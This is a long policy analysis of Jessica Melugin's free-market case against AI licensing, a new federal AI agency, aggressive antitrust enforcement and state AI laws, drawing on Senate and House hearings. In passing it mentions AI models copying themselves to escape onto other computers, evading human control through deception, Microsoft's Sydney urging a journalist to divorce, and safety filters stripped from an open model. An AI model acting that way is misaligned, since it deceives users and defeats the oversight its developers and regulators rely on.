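# Jessica Melugin's free-market case against AI licensing and a federal AI agency

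## The 2023 proposal to license AI, and Melugin's answer

Jessica Melugin is an American technology policy analyst who was director of the Center for Technology and Innovation at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. CEI says her fields include antitrust, online privacy, artificial intelligence, telecommunications and social media content. She studied government and art history at Claremont McKenna College, where she wrote her honors thesis on the development of American antitrust law as it relates to the government's monopoly case against Microsoft.

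Fred Smith Jr. founded CEI in 1984. It takes no government grants, and its mission, according to its *Our Mission*, is to reform "America's unaccountable regulatory state". CEI says the center Melugin directed promotes "market discipline as superior to regulatory intervention".

Melugin has opposed both AI licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI models, and a new federal agency for AI. The two ideas are often proposed together. She favors light-touch governance, which means relying on existing law and dealing with harms as they appear. Most of her commentary on AI is short (press statements, op-eds, testimony, and radio interviews), and her case against licensing starts with a three-paragraph reaction to a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023.

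### What Altman asked for

The hearing came six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day.

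In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman answered that he would set up a new agency to license all work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses. He would write safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

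He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest licensing threshold to write would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but that he preferred one based on capability. He suggested off the cuff that it could cover models that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, or models that could help create novel biological agents. Smaller companies, open-source projects and academic researchers would work under a different framework. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

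Of the instruments on offer, only licensing requires an official's approval before a developer can build or release a model. Under a reporting duty, the developer tells the government what it is building and how the tests went, and then goes ahead. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear what, if anything, the government could do. With voluntary testing, the company runs the tests and judges the results itself, as OpenAI did for more than six months before it released GPT-4. Under liability, a court decides who pays after a product has gone on sale and harmed someone. Senator Josh Hawley preferred liability ("Why don't we just let people sue you?"), and Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more.

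### Melugin's arguments

CEI published Melugin's reaction the same day. It is a press quotation, so she asserts her conclusions without giving most of the premises. She supplied some of them that August in an op-ed for Fox News.

Her main argument is that AI will bring "unpredictable challenges" and that regulatory history gives no support to the belief that bureaucrats and politicians can anticipate and avoid them. In *We need to avoid a 'ready, fire, aim!' approach to AI regulation*, Melugin (2023) wrote more bluntly that politicians and regulators "are not psychic" and that only trial and error in the marketplace can show which problems are real. This argument assumes that the important harms are hard to foresee, and that society can tolerate discovering them through experience because each error is small enough to correct.

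OpenAI accepts the first premise. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that the company cannot anticipate every beneficial use, abuse or failure of its technology. The two sides disagree about the second premise, which Melugin hardly defended. On threats to human survival, she wrote that there was no need yet for immediate concern, and that "assumedly, we'll have learned more about safeguards by the time we are" at that point. She was hoping that people would learn enough about safeguards before the threats became pressing.

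The knowledge argument counts against all ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before any harm has occurred. It is strongest against licensing, because an official must grant or deny a license when the least evidence is available. It does not rule out an agency that only investigates incidents, or rules for the harms Melugin herself called obvious, those involving intellectual property and privacy.

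She also said that technology will outpace regulation. Her argument assumes that regulators take longer to revise a rule than developers take to change the product, and that outdated rules do damage. Altman unintentionally supported her point when he told Ossoff that any computing threshold would have to change, and would have to fall if algorithms became more efficient. But senators at the same hearing drew a different conclusion from the same premise. Peter Welch said that he wanted a standing agency because Congress cannot keep up with the speed of technology. Slowness is a good objection to a statute that sets numerical thresholds, or to a licensing office with a queue, but a weaker one to an agency as such, which can at least amend its own rules without an act of Congress.

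Melugin also claims that private firms will respond to problems "better and faster than regulation". To do so, firms need both the knowledge to fix a fault and a reason to fix it. Marcus's testimony includes cases that support her claim and one that doesn't. Companies withdrew two earlier systems, Tay and Meta's Galactica, after problems came to light, but Microsoft kept its Sydney chatbot on the market after it had urged a journalist to get a divorce. Firms have a strong reason to act when the harm falls on customers who can leave, and a weaker one when it falls on strangers, such as the victims of a pathogen designed with a model's help. If Melugin is right, her argument counts against a fair number of existing agencies as well as any new one.

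Another of Melugin's concerns is what she called "political motives", the idea that officials with discretion will use it for their own ends or their party's. Licensing is the worst case because a firm cannot trade once officials revoke its license. Any agency that chooses whom to investigate has a milder version of this power. This is a difficulty for Melugin's case, because the existing agencies she would rely on have it too.

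Her op-ed also argued specifically against a new agency. The Federal Register listed 435 regulatory agencies, and she found it hard to believe that together they lacked the authority to deal with whatever AI might bring. She also doubted that one more agency could have enough expertise for a technology with uses in so many industries. Others had made this point right after the hearing. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Sudden Push to Require Licenses for Advanced AI Sparks Major Debate* (2023) quotes the foundation's Daniel Castro, who pointed out that AI in healthcare is different from AI in transportation. Montgomery made a similar case to the senators on IBM's behalf, but she agreed with Senator Chris Coons when he objected that existing regulators lack resources and legal powers. The number of agencies also doesn't show whether any of them could stop a dangerous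 model. Anderljung and Korinek reviewed the powers that might be used (presidential emergency powers and those of the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Energy) and concluded that none was designed for that purpose.

### Rent seeking, with numbers

Melugin opened her statement by charging that leading firms welcome, and often request, rules that keep "up-and-coming competitors at bay". Economists call this rent seeking, which means trying to gain income through government favor instead of through better products. It is closely related to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The argument depends on compliance costing roughly the same whatever the size of the firm.

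In a hypothetical case, a license costs every AI developer $2 million a year in tests, security audits and legal fees. A small firm has 100,000 customers who each pay $100 a year, so it has $10 million in revenue and keeps 15% of that, or $1.5 million, as profit. A large firm with the same price and margin has 100 million customers, so it has $10 billion in revenue and $1.5 billion in profit.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
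|---|---|---|
| License cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.02% |
| License cost per customer | $20 | 2 cents |
| Profit before the license | $1.5 million | $1.5 billion |
| Profit after the license | a loss of $0.5 million | $1.498 billion |

If the small firm keeps all its customers, it must raise its price by 5% to break even and by 20% to keep its old profit. If two such firms close and their customers move to the large firm, the large firm gains $20 million in revenue and, at the same margin, $3 million in profit. Its license cost $2 million, so it has a reason to ask for the rule even if the rule makes nobody safer.

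The table does not include the risk that a license will be refused. A critic of the same hearing argued in Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* that investors would hesitate to back a company that might not get its license. Unlike a large firm, a start-up usually cannot pay for a year of waiting with income from other business.

None of this shows what Altman's motives were. He himself told Welch that one of the perils of an agency was a burden which "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't." The incumbents were also divided, since IBM, by far the oldest company represented, argued against a new agency. But rent seeking does not require bad faith, because a rule can protect incumbents whatever its proposers intended.

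The obvious reply is that the license could apply only above a high level of capability. The small firm in the example would then pay nothing, and the large incumbent would pay $2 million. Anderljung and Korinek expected the most advanced models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing power before long, so $2 million would be a small expense for their developers.

This undermines most of Melugin's argument as she stated it. She called the proposal "one-size-fits-all", although Altman had described at least two levels of regulation that morning. The label better fits the positions of some senators. Welch, for example, said that nobody should build an AI system without a license, and mentioned no threshold.

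Part of Melugin's objection still holds. An incumbent has most cause to fear the rival that is about to cross the capability threshold, and that firm would need a license just as it became a serious competitor. Officials could also move the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers will reach any fixed level of capability, and established firms will have the most staff to send to the meetings where officials revise the threshold. Anderljung and Korinek conceded that heavier burdens at the top of the market may leave it more concentrated, and proposed public subsidies for smaller players and antitrust enforcement as remedies. Altman told the senators that the resources required would limit training of the leading models to a few companies in any case. It is therefore fair to say that licensing would worsen existing concentration, though this is a smaller charge than Melugin's.

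### Who has to prove what

Under licensing, the developer must show that a product is acceptable before selling it. The opposite principle is called permissionless innovation. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer, who wrote a book about it and works at the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank. The Mercatus Center's *Technology and Innovation* says that under this principle, experimentation with new technologies should "generally be permitted by default". Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2024 that policy should not treat new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", and that Congress should build on the powers of existing agencies before creating a new one. Fraud, discrimination and dangerous products would remain illegal, but the state would have to make its case before restricting a product.

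The phrase "permissionless innovation" describes Melugin's position, but it is not her term. In the op-ed she wrote of a "light-touch regulatory approach", and of allowing innovation and then dealing with "the bumps as they come". Her test is also a little stricter than the usual one. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a paper that applies permissionless innovation to AI, makes an exception where someone can present a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, which leaves room for a well-supported prediction. Melugin asked for proof of "actual market failure", and wrote that only letting AI evolve can reveal it. Read literally, her test could not be met by any forecast, however strong the evidence.

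### The case for a regulator

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, is an unexpected ally of Melugin's on licensing. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he called a license "an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". He had run perhaps the largest federal licensing program, with more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. By his account, its purpose shifted from protecting the public interest to protecting the businesses lucky enough to hold a license. He also raised a practical objection that Melugin did not. Anyone can download an open-source model, so licensing the largest developers would leave a great deal of "pirate AI" unlicensed, like the pirate radio stations that broadcast from attics.

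Wheeler still wanted a new federal agency. It would set standards for the effects of AI products, as a building code requires a house to withstand an earthquake without telling the builder how to build it, and it would have the power to enforce them on everyone. Melugin answers this proposal only partly. Her rent-seeking argument is stronger here, because Wheeler would drop the threshold, which protected small firms in Altman's proposal. Wheeler's account of the FCC also supports her argument. If broadcasters wore down the FCC's public-interest rules, as he says they did, AI companies might do the same to the new agency's standards. Her knowledge argument is somewhat weaker, since officials can set standards for effects without guessing how the technology will work, though they must still decide in advance which effects to forbid.

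The case for licensing depends on regulators acting early. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided the development of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) into three stages and proposed that each could need a license. Microsoft would need one for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith started with the data center because some harms come before release. If its security is weak, a foreign state can steal the model during training, before customers or courts have a chance to react.

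Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, would accept licensing without a new agency, and named the Commerce and Energy departments as possible places to house it. Wheeler wanted a new agency but opposed licensing, so the two proposals are separable. Melugin does not distinguish between them in her statement, and a reader who accepts her case against one may think she has refuted both. Smith also conceded several points to her side, writing that the science of testing AI models was in its infancy, that the federal government lacked expertise in machine learning, and that excessive or overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies.

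Anderljung and Korinek accepted Melugin's strongest premise, that nobody can reliably predict what a frontier model will be able to do, but used it to argue for regulation. Researchers had worked with GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered that it reasoned better if told to think step by step. A dangerous ability could stay hidden in the same way, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download. Anderljung and Korinek cited a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. For the riskiest systems, they suggested a "safety case", in which the company argues to a regulator that its model poses no unacceptable risk and the regulator probes the evidence. This partly answers the objection that officials cannot predict the future, because the firm, which knows the most, makes the prediction. But the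 regulator must still be able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

Melugin's statement came more than seven months before these articles, so she could not have rebutted them in it. But Altman had already mentioned biological agents at the hearing, and Melugin explains in neither her statement nor her op-ed how trial and error would deal with harm that cannot be undone.

Opponents of licensing had a better argument available than the one Melugin gave. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues compared the worries about AI to those about synthetic biology in 2010, when commentators feared that amateurs would soon be making viruses at home. Those disasters did not happen. They found that the language models of 2023 might add little to what a determined person could learn from a library, and that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more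 good than controls on models. They advised against a new "super-agency" for AI, but they wanted the government to collect reports of harmful incidents, which is more than Melugin proposed.

Their judgment of the danger applied to the models of that time. In a 2026 radio interview, summarized in Chicago's Morning Answer's *Jessica Melugin*, Melugin described how Anthropic had released its newest model. Users who ask it about bioweapons or software exploits get an older model instead, and about 200 organizations had access before the public did so that they could find the weak points in their own systems. She offered this as evidence that companies have their own reasons to be careful, and it is decent evidence. It also shows that a developer can foresee a serious harm and prepare for it before release, without waiting for the market to reveal it. Melugin could answer that the company saw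 the danger and no official did, but that is why Anderljung and Korinek would put the burden of proof on the company.

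## The Biden order, antitrust and the House hearing of April 2025

Congress did not enact Altman's licensing proposal. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which created no licenses. Its main requirement for AI developers applied to any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. The company had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, how it protected the model from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. Biden took his authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950.

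The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), targeted models that could help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines for testing such models. Developers did not have to follow the guidelines, and they could release a model that had done badly in its tests as long as they reported the results.

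President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On April 2, Melugin testified before the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee. Rep. Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, asked whether the Biden administration had bypassed Congress. She answered yes, according to the Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and called the order "a perfect example of the rush to regulate". She said it had put "large restrictions" on how people may innovate, using rules that had gone through neither Congress nor the courts. She added that she disagreed with the rules and would not have supported the order even if she had agreed with them.

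"Large restrictions" is an exaggeration, since a duty to report takes staff time and exposes trade secrets to officials but blocks nothing. Other critics made the stronger complaint that the reports were a first step. On the day Biden signed the order, Thierer warned in The Washington Times (2023) of a "back-door regulatory regime for AI" built from voluntary guidelines. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a fellow witness of Melugin's, told the subcommittee that the order had in effect directed agencies across the government to work out how to regulate AI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports, but it never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order before anyone could learn whether these critics were right.

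Melugin's procedural objection applies regardless of how burdensome the rules were. Chilson (2024) had raised it a year earlier, testifying to Congress that the order imposed new burdens without congressional authorization. The administration answered that Congress had given the president this power in 1950, so the dispute is about whether a law written for military supply covers software. Melugin went further and said that making rules this way is "always a mistake", including when she agrees with the president.

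The order also poses a problem for her 2023 argument that officials can't foresee what AI will do, because reporting is a fairly easy way for them to find out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told his followers that "you can't manage what you can't measure" and welcomed the order's emphasis on testing for that reason.

### The case for restraint in antitrust

Biden's order also told agencies to address the risk that dominant firms would use their chips, computing power, cloud storage and data to disadvantage competitors. Antitrust law, the usual tool for this, forbids cartels, the abuse of monopoly power, and mergers that substantially reduce competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department both enforce it. Melugin spent most of her testimony arguing that they should apply it sparingly to AI.

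She began by saying that antitrust enforcers are no better than anyone else at predicting the future, so their default should be humility. This argument applies well to merger review, where officials must predict how a deal will change a market, but less well to monopoly cases, where a court judges past conduct. Judging past conduct is close to the case-by-case response to harm that she recommends elsewhere.

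She cited two old cases as evidence. The government sued IBM in 1969 and gave up 13 years later. The government also won a ruling that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but she thought innovation had made most of the charges moot by then. The cases show that courts are slow, but they don't show that the lawsuits were useless, because nobody can observe how Microsoft would have treated young internet companies if it had not been in court. Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who also opposed heavy enforcement, was more careful on this point. He told the subcommittee that the past 40 years "have taught us to be wary" of assuming that markets correct themselves.

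Melugin then asked enforcers to return to the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on prices, quality and output for consumers. She accused Biden's officials of believing that "big is bad" and of pursuing "vague social goals". Many antitrust scholars share the complaint. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Economics or Populism?*, defends economics as the basis of antitrust law against a movement more concerned with the political influence of large firms. But accepting the standard doesn't commit anyone to light enforcement. Hovenkamp also writes that current antitrust law has a number of problems, and Moss (2026), in *Charting a Center-Left Course For Antitrust Enforcement*, would keep the standard while reading it broadly and enforcing the presumption against mergers between large direct competitors.

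Melugin's employer, CEI, advocates abolishing antitrust law, but she told the subcommittee only that enforcers should apply it modestly and on economic grounds.

Her most practical argument concerned start-ups, many of which raise their first money on the expectation that a large firm will eventually buy them. Suppose an investor is considering putting $10 million into a new AI company. There is a 5% chance that the company grows large on its own and the stake becomes worth $100 million, and a 30% chance that a bigger firm buys it and the stake pays $25 million. Otherwise the investor loses the $10 million. The expected return is $5 million plus $7.5 million, or $12.5 million, so the investment is worth making. If regulators block half of the purchases, and the companies then fail, the expected return falls to $8.75 million, which is less than the investor would put in.

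The logic is sound, but its force depends on how many purchases regulators block. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Antitrust Enforcement in the Crosshairs* says that Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had each acquired hundreds of companies, and that until recently the agencies had challenged none of those deals. Some of the $25 million may also be the price of removing a future competitor, and that part of the investor's return comes at the expense of customers.

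Melugin has also objected to the paperwork that mergers require. The Daily Economy's *Republican Antitrust Officials Shouldn't Behave Like Progressives* quotes her as saying that new rules would raise the time needed for each merger filing from 37 hours to 144, at a total cost of about $350 million. At $500 an hour, the extra 107 hours come to $53,500 per filing. In 2025, companies generally had to file only for deals above $126 million, so this is about 0.04% of the smallest such deal. The money is wasted if the information is useless, but the amount is too small to determine whether anyone funds a start-up.

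### Is AI competitive?

Melugin told the subcommittee that competition in AI "seems to be thriving", and gave three pieces of evidence. OpenAI, little known before November 2022, still had the most used language model. The large technology firms planned to invest more than $300 billion in AI that year, which she would not expect from comfortable monopolists. Open models let small developers build on work that others had paid for.

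Chilson added that eleven developers had produced a model as good as GPT-4 in 2024, and that the price of access to leading models had fallen by 80 or 90 percent in a year. The falling prices are the best evidence here, because they are what the consumer welfare standard is supposed to measure. The $300 billion is more ambiguous. Firms spend heavily when they fear their rivals, but few newcomers can enter a market where keeping up costs tens of billions of dollars a year.

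Alvaro Bedoya, who was contesting in court Trump's recent decision to remove him from the FTC, argued that successes like OpenAI's were less independent than they looked. An AI start-up needs chips, cloud computing, data and skilled people, and the established firms control much of the cloud. In January 2025 FTC staff had reported on three partnerships in which large cloud providers invested in AI developers in return for equity and a share of revenue. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the provider's cloud services. Bedoya worried that such terms give a provider a reason to keep scarce computing power for its partner. He quoted an internal document in which one provider acknowledged that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups.

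Coniglio replied that this concern was "very premature" while so many firms were competing, and that the partnerships gave start-ups patient capital. The document Bedoya quoted is evidence about how start-ups get access to computing, a subject Melugin's testimony doesn't cover. It doesn't settle whether the concern is justified, because a provider may turn customers away during a shortage without intending to favor anyone.

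Bedoya also answered Melugin's warning about blocked mergers. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, had agreed in 2020 to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion. The FTC sued, and the companies dropped the deal. Bedoya said Arm was worth $114 billion on the morning of the hearing.

The example shows that a company can prosper after regulators stop its sale, but not that Arm prospered for that reason. Demand for AI raised the value of most chip companies in those years, and Nvidia's shares rose about ninefold between the announcement of the deal and the hearing. Arm's owner, SoftBank, was to receive $21.5 billion of the price in Nvidia shares, which would have grown to more than $190 billion, so SoftBank would have made more money from the merger. A share price also doesn't measure competition. Bedoya's real claim was that Arm's other customers kept access to its designs on fair terms, and testing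 it would require looking at licenses and products. The case also has little bearing on Melugin's start-ups, since Arm was a mature company that was able to go public instead.

### Price fixing by software

Bedoya's other example was rent. The Justice Department had sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords feed their private data into a common pool, which the software uses to advise each of them. If they all follow the advice, rents can rise together even if the landlords never talk to each other.

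Melugin answered that existing law covers this. "Price fixing is still price fixing", she told Gooden, whether people do it in a smoky room or with an algorithm. Her position was more moderate than that of some of her allies. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Spurious Antitrust Suits Will Harm American Innovation* called the RealPage case "bogus".

She is right about the easy cases. If landlords agree to follow the software, the agreement is illegal, and the software is just the means. But the law against price fixing requires an agreement, and Coniglio noted in his testimony that algorithms might help a few large sellers reach the same result without one. Without an agreement, there may be nothing to prosecute. The Justice Department has since settled with RealPage, so its case never produced a verdict on what counts as an agreement. Private plaintiffs have brought class actions over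 similar pricing tools, according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*.

Melugin's approach also relies on agencies that can enforce existing law once harm appears. Bedoya described an FTC case over insulin prices in which the only members able to act as judges were he and another commissioner, both of whom Trump had removed. The other two members had recused themselves. The FTC had suspended the case the day before the hearing. Melugin did not comment on this.

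### The comparison with Europe

Melugin testified that eight of the world's ten most valuable technology firms were American and none were European. She attributed this to America's light regulation and its consumer welfare approach to antitrust, and said that the European Union had "run this experiment for us". Her main example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. She said that it hurt the whole industry, and small firms most.

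Research on the GDPR largely supports her argument. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the entry of new ones fell by half. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that investment in young European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones.

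*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) provides the best evidence on small firms. It examines the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising. These studies measure the GDPR's economic harm but not the value of the privacy that Europeans gained, and some of the vanished apps may have been unable to handle personal data lawfully.

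Neither the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, nor the later EU laws on digital markets and AI can explain the top-ten list, because Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook had already become giants in America by then. Coniglio's version of the argument avoids this problem because he pointed to 40 years of European competition policy, which he said protected small competitors at the expense of innovation. He called this only part of the reason. Europe also has many languages and national markets, and less venture capital. Rep. Lou Correa, a California Democrat, credited America's ability to attract talent, and put into the record an article reporting that 65% of top AI companies had immigrant founders.

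China also complicates the comparison. Melugin described it as close behind the United States, and thought it no coincidence that the United States ranked first, China second and Europe third. But Rep. Jerrold Nadler, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, submitted an article that he said showed China enforcing antitrust law more strictly than the United States while its AI industry grows quickly. China also spends billions in public money on AI, so its success doesn't prove that strict enforcement is harmless. The three economies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of regulation.

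Her point about small firms doesn't apply to every European law either. Coniglio told the subcommittee that the EU had learned from the GDPR to aim its rules at large American companies and spare its own smaller ones. He considered this protectionism, and it may be, but a law that applies only to large companies does not crush "the little guy".

### Google, Meta and the money for AI

In 2025 Melugin wrote two essays for the Civitas Institute at the University of Texas. The first, *What Is MAGA Antitrust?*, appeared in April. *A Course Correction on Antitrust*, from the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, attributes the phrase "MAGA antitrust" to Gail Slater, then Trump's antitrust chief at the Justice Department. Slater had made what she called the conservative case for vigorous enforcement, which dismayed free-market writers. One argued in a piece for the Cato Institute that the new officials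 had kept essential features of the Biden approach.

Melugin (2025), in *Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America's AI Edge*, made the July argument about money. Large technology firms expected to spend $320 billion on AI that year, and much of it came from the search and social media businesses that the government was challenging in court. The FTC wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and Instagram was expected to earn $32 billion from American advertising in 2025, just over half of Meta's US advertising revenue. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. She argued that a government win would cut off the income that paid for America's race with China.

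But if Meta were forced to sell Instagram, it would receive the sale price in exchange for the lost revenue. If Instagram earned $10 billion a year in profit and sold for 15 times that, Meta would have $150 billion in cash, more than twice the $65 billion it planned to spend on AI in 2025. Meta would lose whatever the two businesses gain by working together, and a forced seller may get a poor price. These losses would be real but much smaller than losing the whole revenue stream. Google was paying Apple about $20 billion a year to be its default search engine, so a ban on such payments would at first leave Google with more to spend on AI. Google would lose some traffic later, which is presumably why it was willing to pay.

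The argument is also hard to reconcile with her April testimony, in which she told enforcers to judge cases by consumer welfare and not by other goals. In July she asked them to consider the race with China. She said the cases were bad anyway because they lacked "demonstrable consumer harm". The China argument is therefore needed only if the cases were good, and then she would be asking the government to tolerate illegal monopolies because it approves of what their owners buy.

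Melugin had written that Meta faced pressure from TikTok, YouTube and others, and that the FTC had defined the market too narrowly. In November 2025 a federal judge reached the same conclusion and ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta held a monopoly. The judge in the Google search case had already found an illegal monopoly, but in September 2025 he declined to order the sale of Chrome and required Google to share some data with competitors instead. He wrote that courts should approach remedies with humility, and that generative AI had changed the course of the case. Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, drew the opposite lesson and called for a forward-looking competition policy for AI. By February 2026, Semafor reported, the administration had settled or dropped many of the cases it inherited, and Slater had left.

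### The question of funding

At the hearing, Rep. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, recalled that technology executives had spent two years asking for regulation. He said "three lobbyists" had now come to ask for none, and asked Melugin what had changed. She replied that she was not a lobbyist, and that lobbyists have to register. Johnson said that her funding came from the industry she was there to represent, and moved on before she could respond, leaving his original question unanswered.

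Her correction was accurate, but it didn't address the charge about money. The Guardian reported in October 2019 that Google listed CEI among the groups to which it made substantial contributions. This does not show that Google paid for Melugin's testimony or essays, or that it was still a donor in 2025. CEI opposed antitrust law long before Google existed, so a donor would not have needed to change CEI's position.

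The link matters most where Melugin gives no evidence, as when she calls the Google cases "questionable on their merits". Her claims about the GDPR can be judged by the research, regardless of who pays her. She has asked legislators to notice when a company benefits from the policy it recommends, and Google benefits from weak antitrust enforcement at least as clearly as OpenAI would have benefited from licensing.

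### The exemption request of 2026

In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration meant that the companies were protecting themselves from competitors. Melugin had described the AI market as competitive but had not discussed such a request. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of firms that wanted both safety rules and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the left, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

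The request supports Melugin's account in one respect, because companies that faced no serious competition could slow down whenever they liked without asking anyone. But it also suggests that the leading group is small, since an agreement among a few firms would achieve little if many others could quickly overtake them. Open models and cheap access have let thousands of companies build on AI, but that doesn't mean many companies are at the frontier.

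A joint slowdown is also the kind of conduct the consumer welfare standard is meant to prevent, since it would delay better products for customers. Here antitrust enforcers are blocking what may be a bargain among incumbents, which is a good reason to want strong enforcement. The companies may not need the full exemption anyway. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than people in the debate suggest.

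If the companies sincerely believe that competition pushes each of them to move faster than is safe, Melugin faces a harder problem. Many of the people at risk would not be their customers, and the consumer welfare standard does not count harm to those people. Melugin told the subcommittee that antitrust law is the wrong tool for problems beyond "measurable economic concerns". That is reasonable, but she did not say what the right tool would be.

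## State AI laws and federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

Congress has passed no general law on AI, but the states have passed many AI laws, and Melugin wants federal law to displace most of them, which is called federal preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also list the kinds of state law it is displacing, or regulate a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for the states. A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed with stricter rules, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed.

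Melugin can call for preemption while opposing a federal AI regulator because a statute can remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. CEI's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate*, an unsigned post, gives the example of the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from taxing internet access, first for three years and later permanently. A similar law for AI would leave developers subject to general laws, such as those against fraud, which fits Melugin's light-touch approach. Her objections to a federal AI agency also apply to the agencies that as many as fifty states could create.

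### Why Melugin wants one national rule

At the April 2025 hearing, Melugin told the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust panel that the biggest thing Congress could do for AI was to consider preempting the "rush of State regulations". She thought state legislators meant well and were acting because Congress was not. But she said a patchwork of "50-plus different regulatory regimes" could slow American developers down, a hurdle Chinese firms don't face. She took a firmer position in a December 12 statement in CEI's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness*, saying that the country needs preemption of "most state AI regulation" and that Congress should codify it.

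She also said that much of the AI business "is clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. This shows that Congress can preempt state AI laws, but not that it should. States regulate many products that cross their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

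In a radio interview that month, summarized in Chicago's Morning Answer's *Trump AI Order Sparks Debate Over Innovation, Federal Authority, and Parental Rights*, Melugin also warned that companies would default to the most restrictive rules, so that California or New York would in effect regulate the whole country. This partly undercuts her complaint about fifty regimes, because a company that follows California's rules everywhere has one rulebook, though voters in the other 49 states had no say in it. The patchwork is a problem in its own right only where states require different paperwork or where obeying one rule makes it hard to obey another. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, gave an example of such a conflict at a debate in December 2026, citing online safety laws that make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith,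 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The comparison with China is weaker. China's national government regulates AI heavily, even though Chinese firms don't deal with fifty legislatures at home. At the April hearing, Nadler put into the record a survey of China's AI rules, which he said were more numerous than America's. State laws also apply to any company that sells in the state, so a Chinese company that wants customers in New York has the same legal duties as an American one, although New York would find it harder to enforce them.

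Melugin's small-firm argument was originally about Europe's GDPR, but she told the subcommittee that many US regulatory proposals would have the same effect. She named no state law in her testimony, her December statement or the radio interview. She objects to the number of regimes rather than to what any particular state requires.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing existing and new state and local laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Melugin covered the ban in a news report for the Washington Examiner, *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. She attributed the case for the ban to its "proponents", quoted Adam Thierer in favor, and described the opposition of 40 state attorneys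 general and 35 California legislators. The proponents' arguments were the ones she had made to Congress in April, but her article did not endorse the ban or say whether ten years was the right length.

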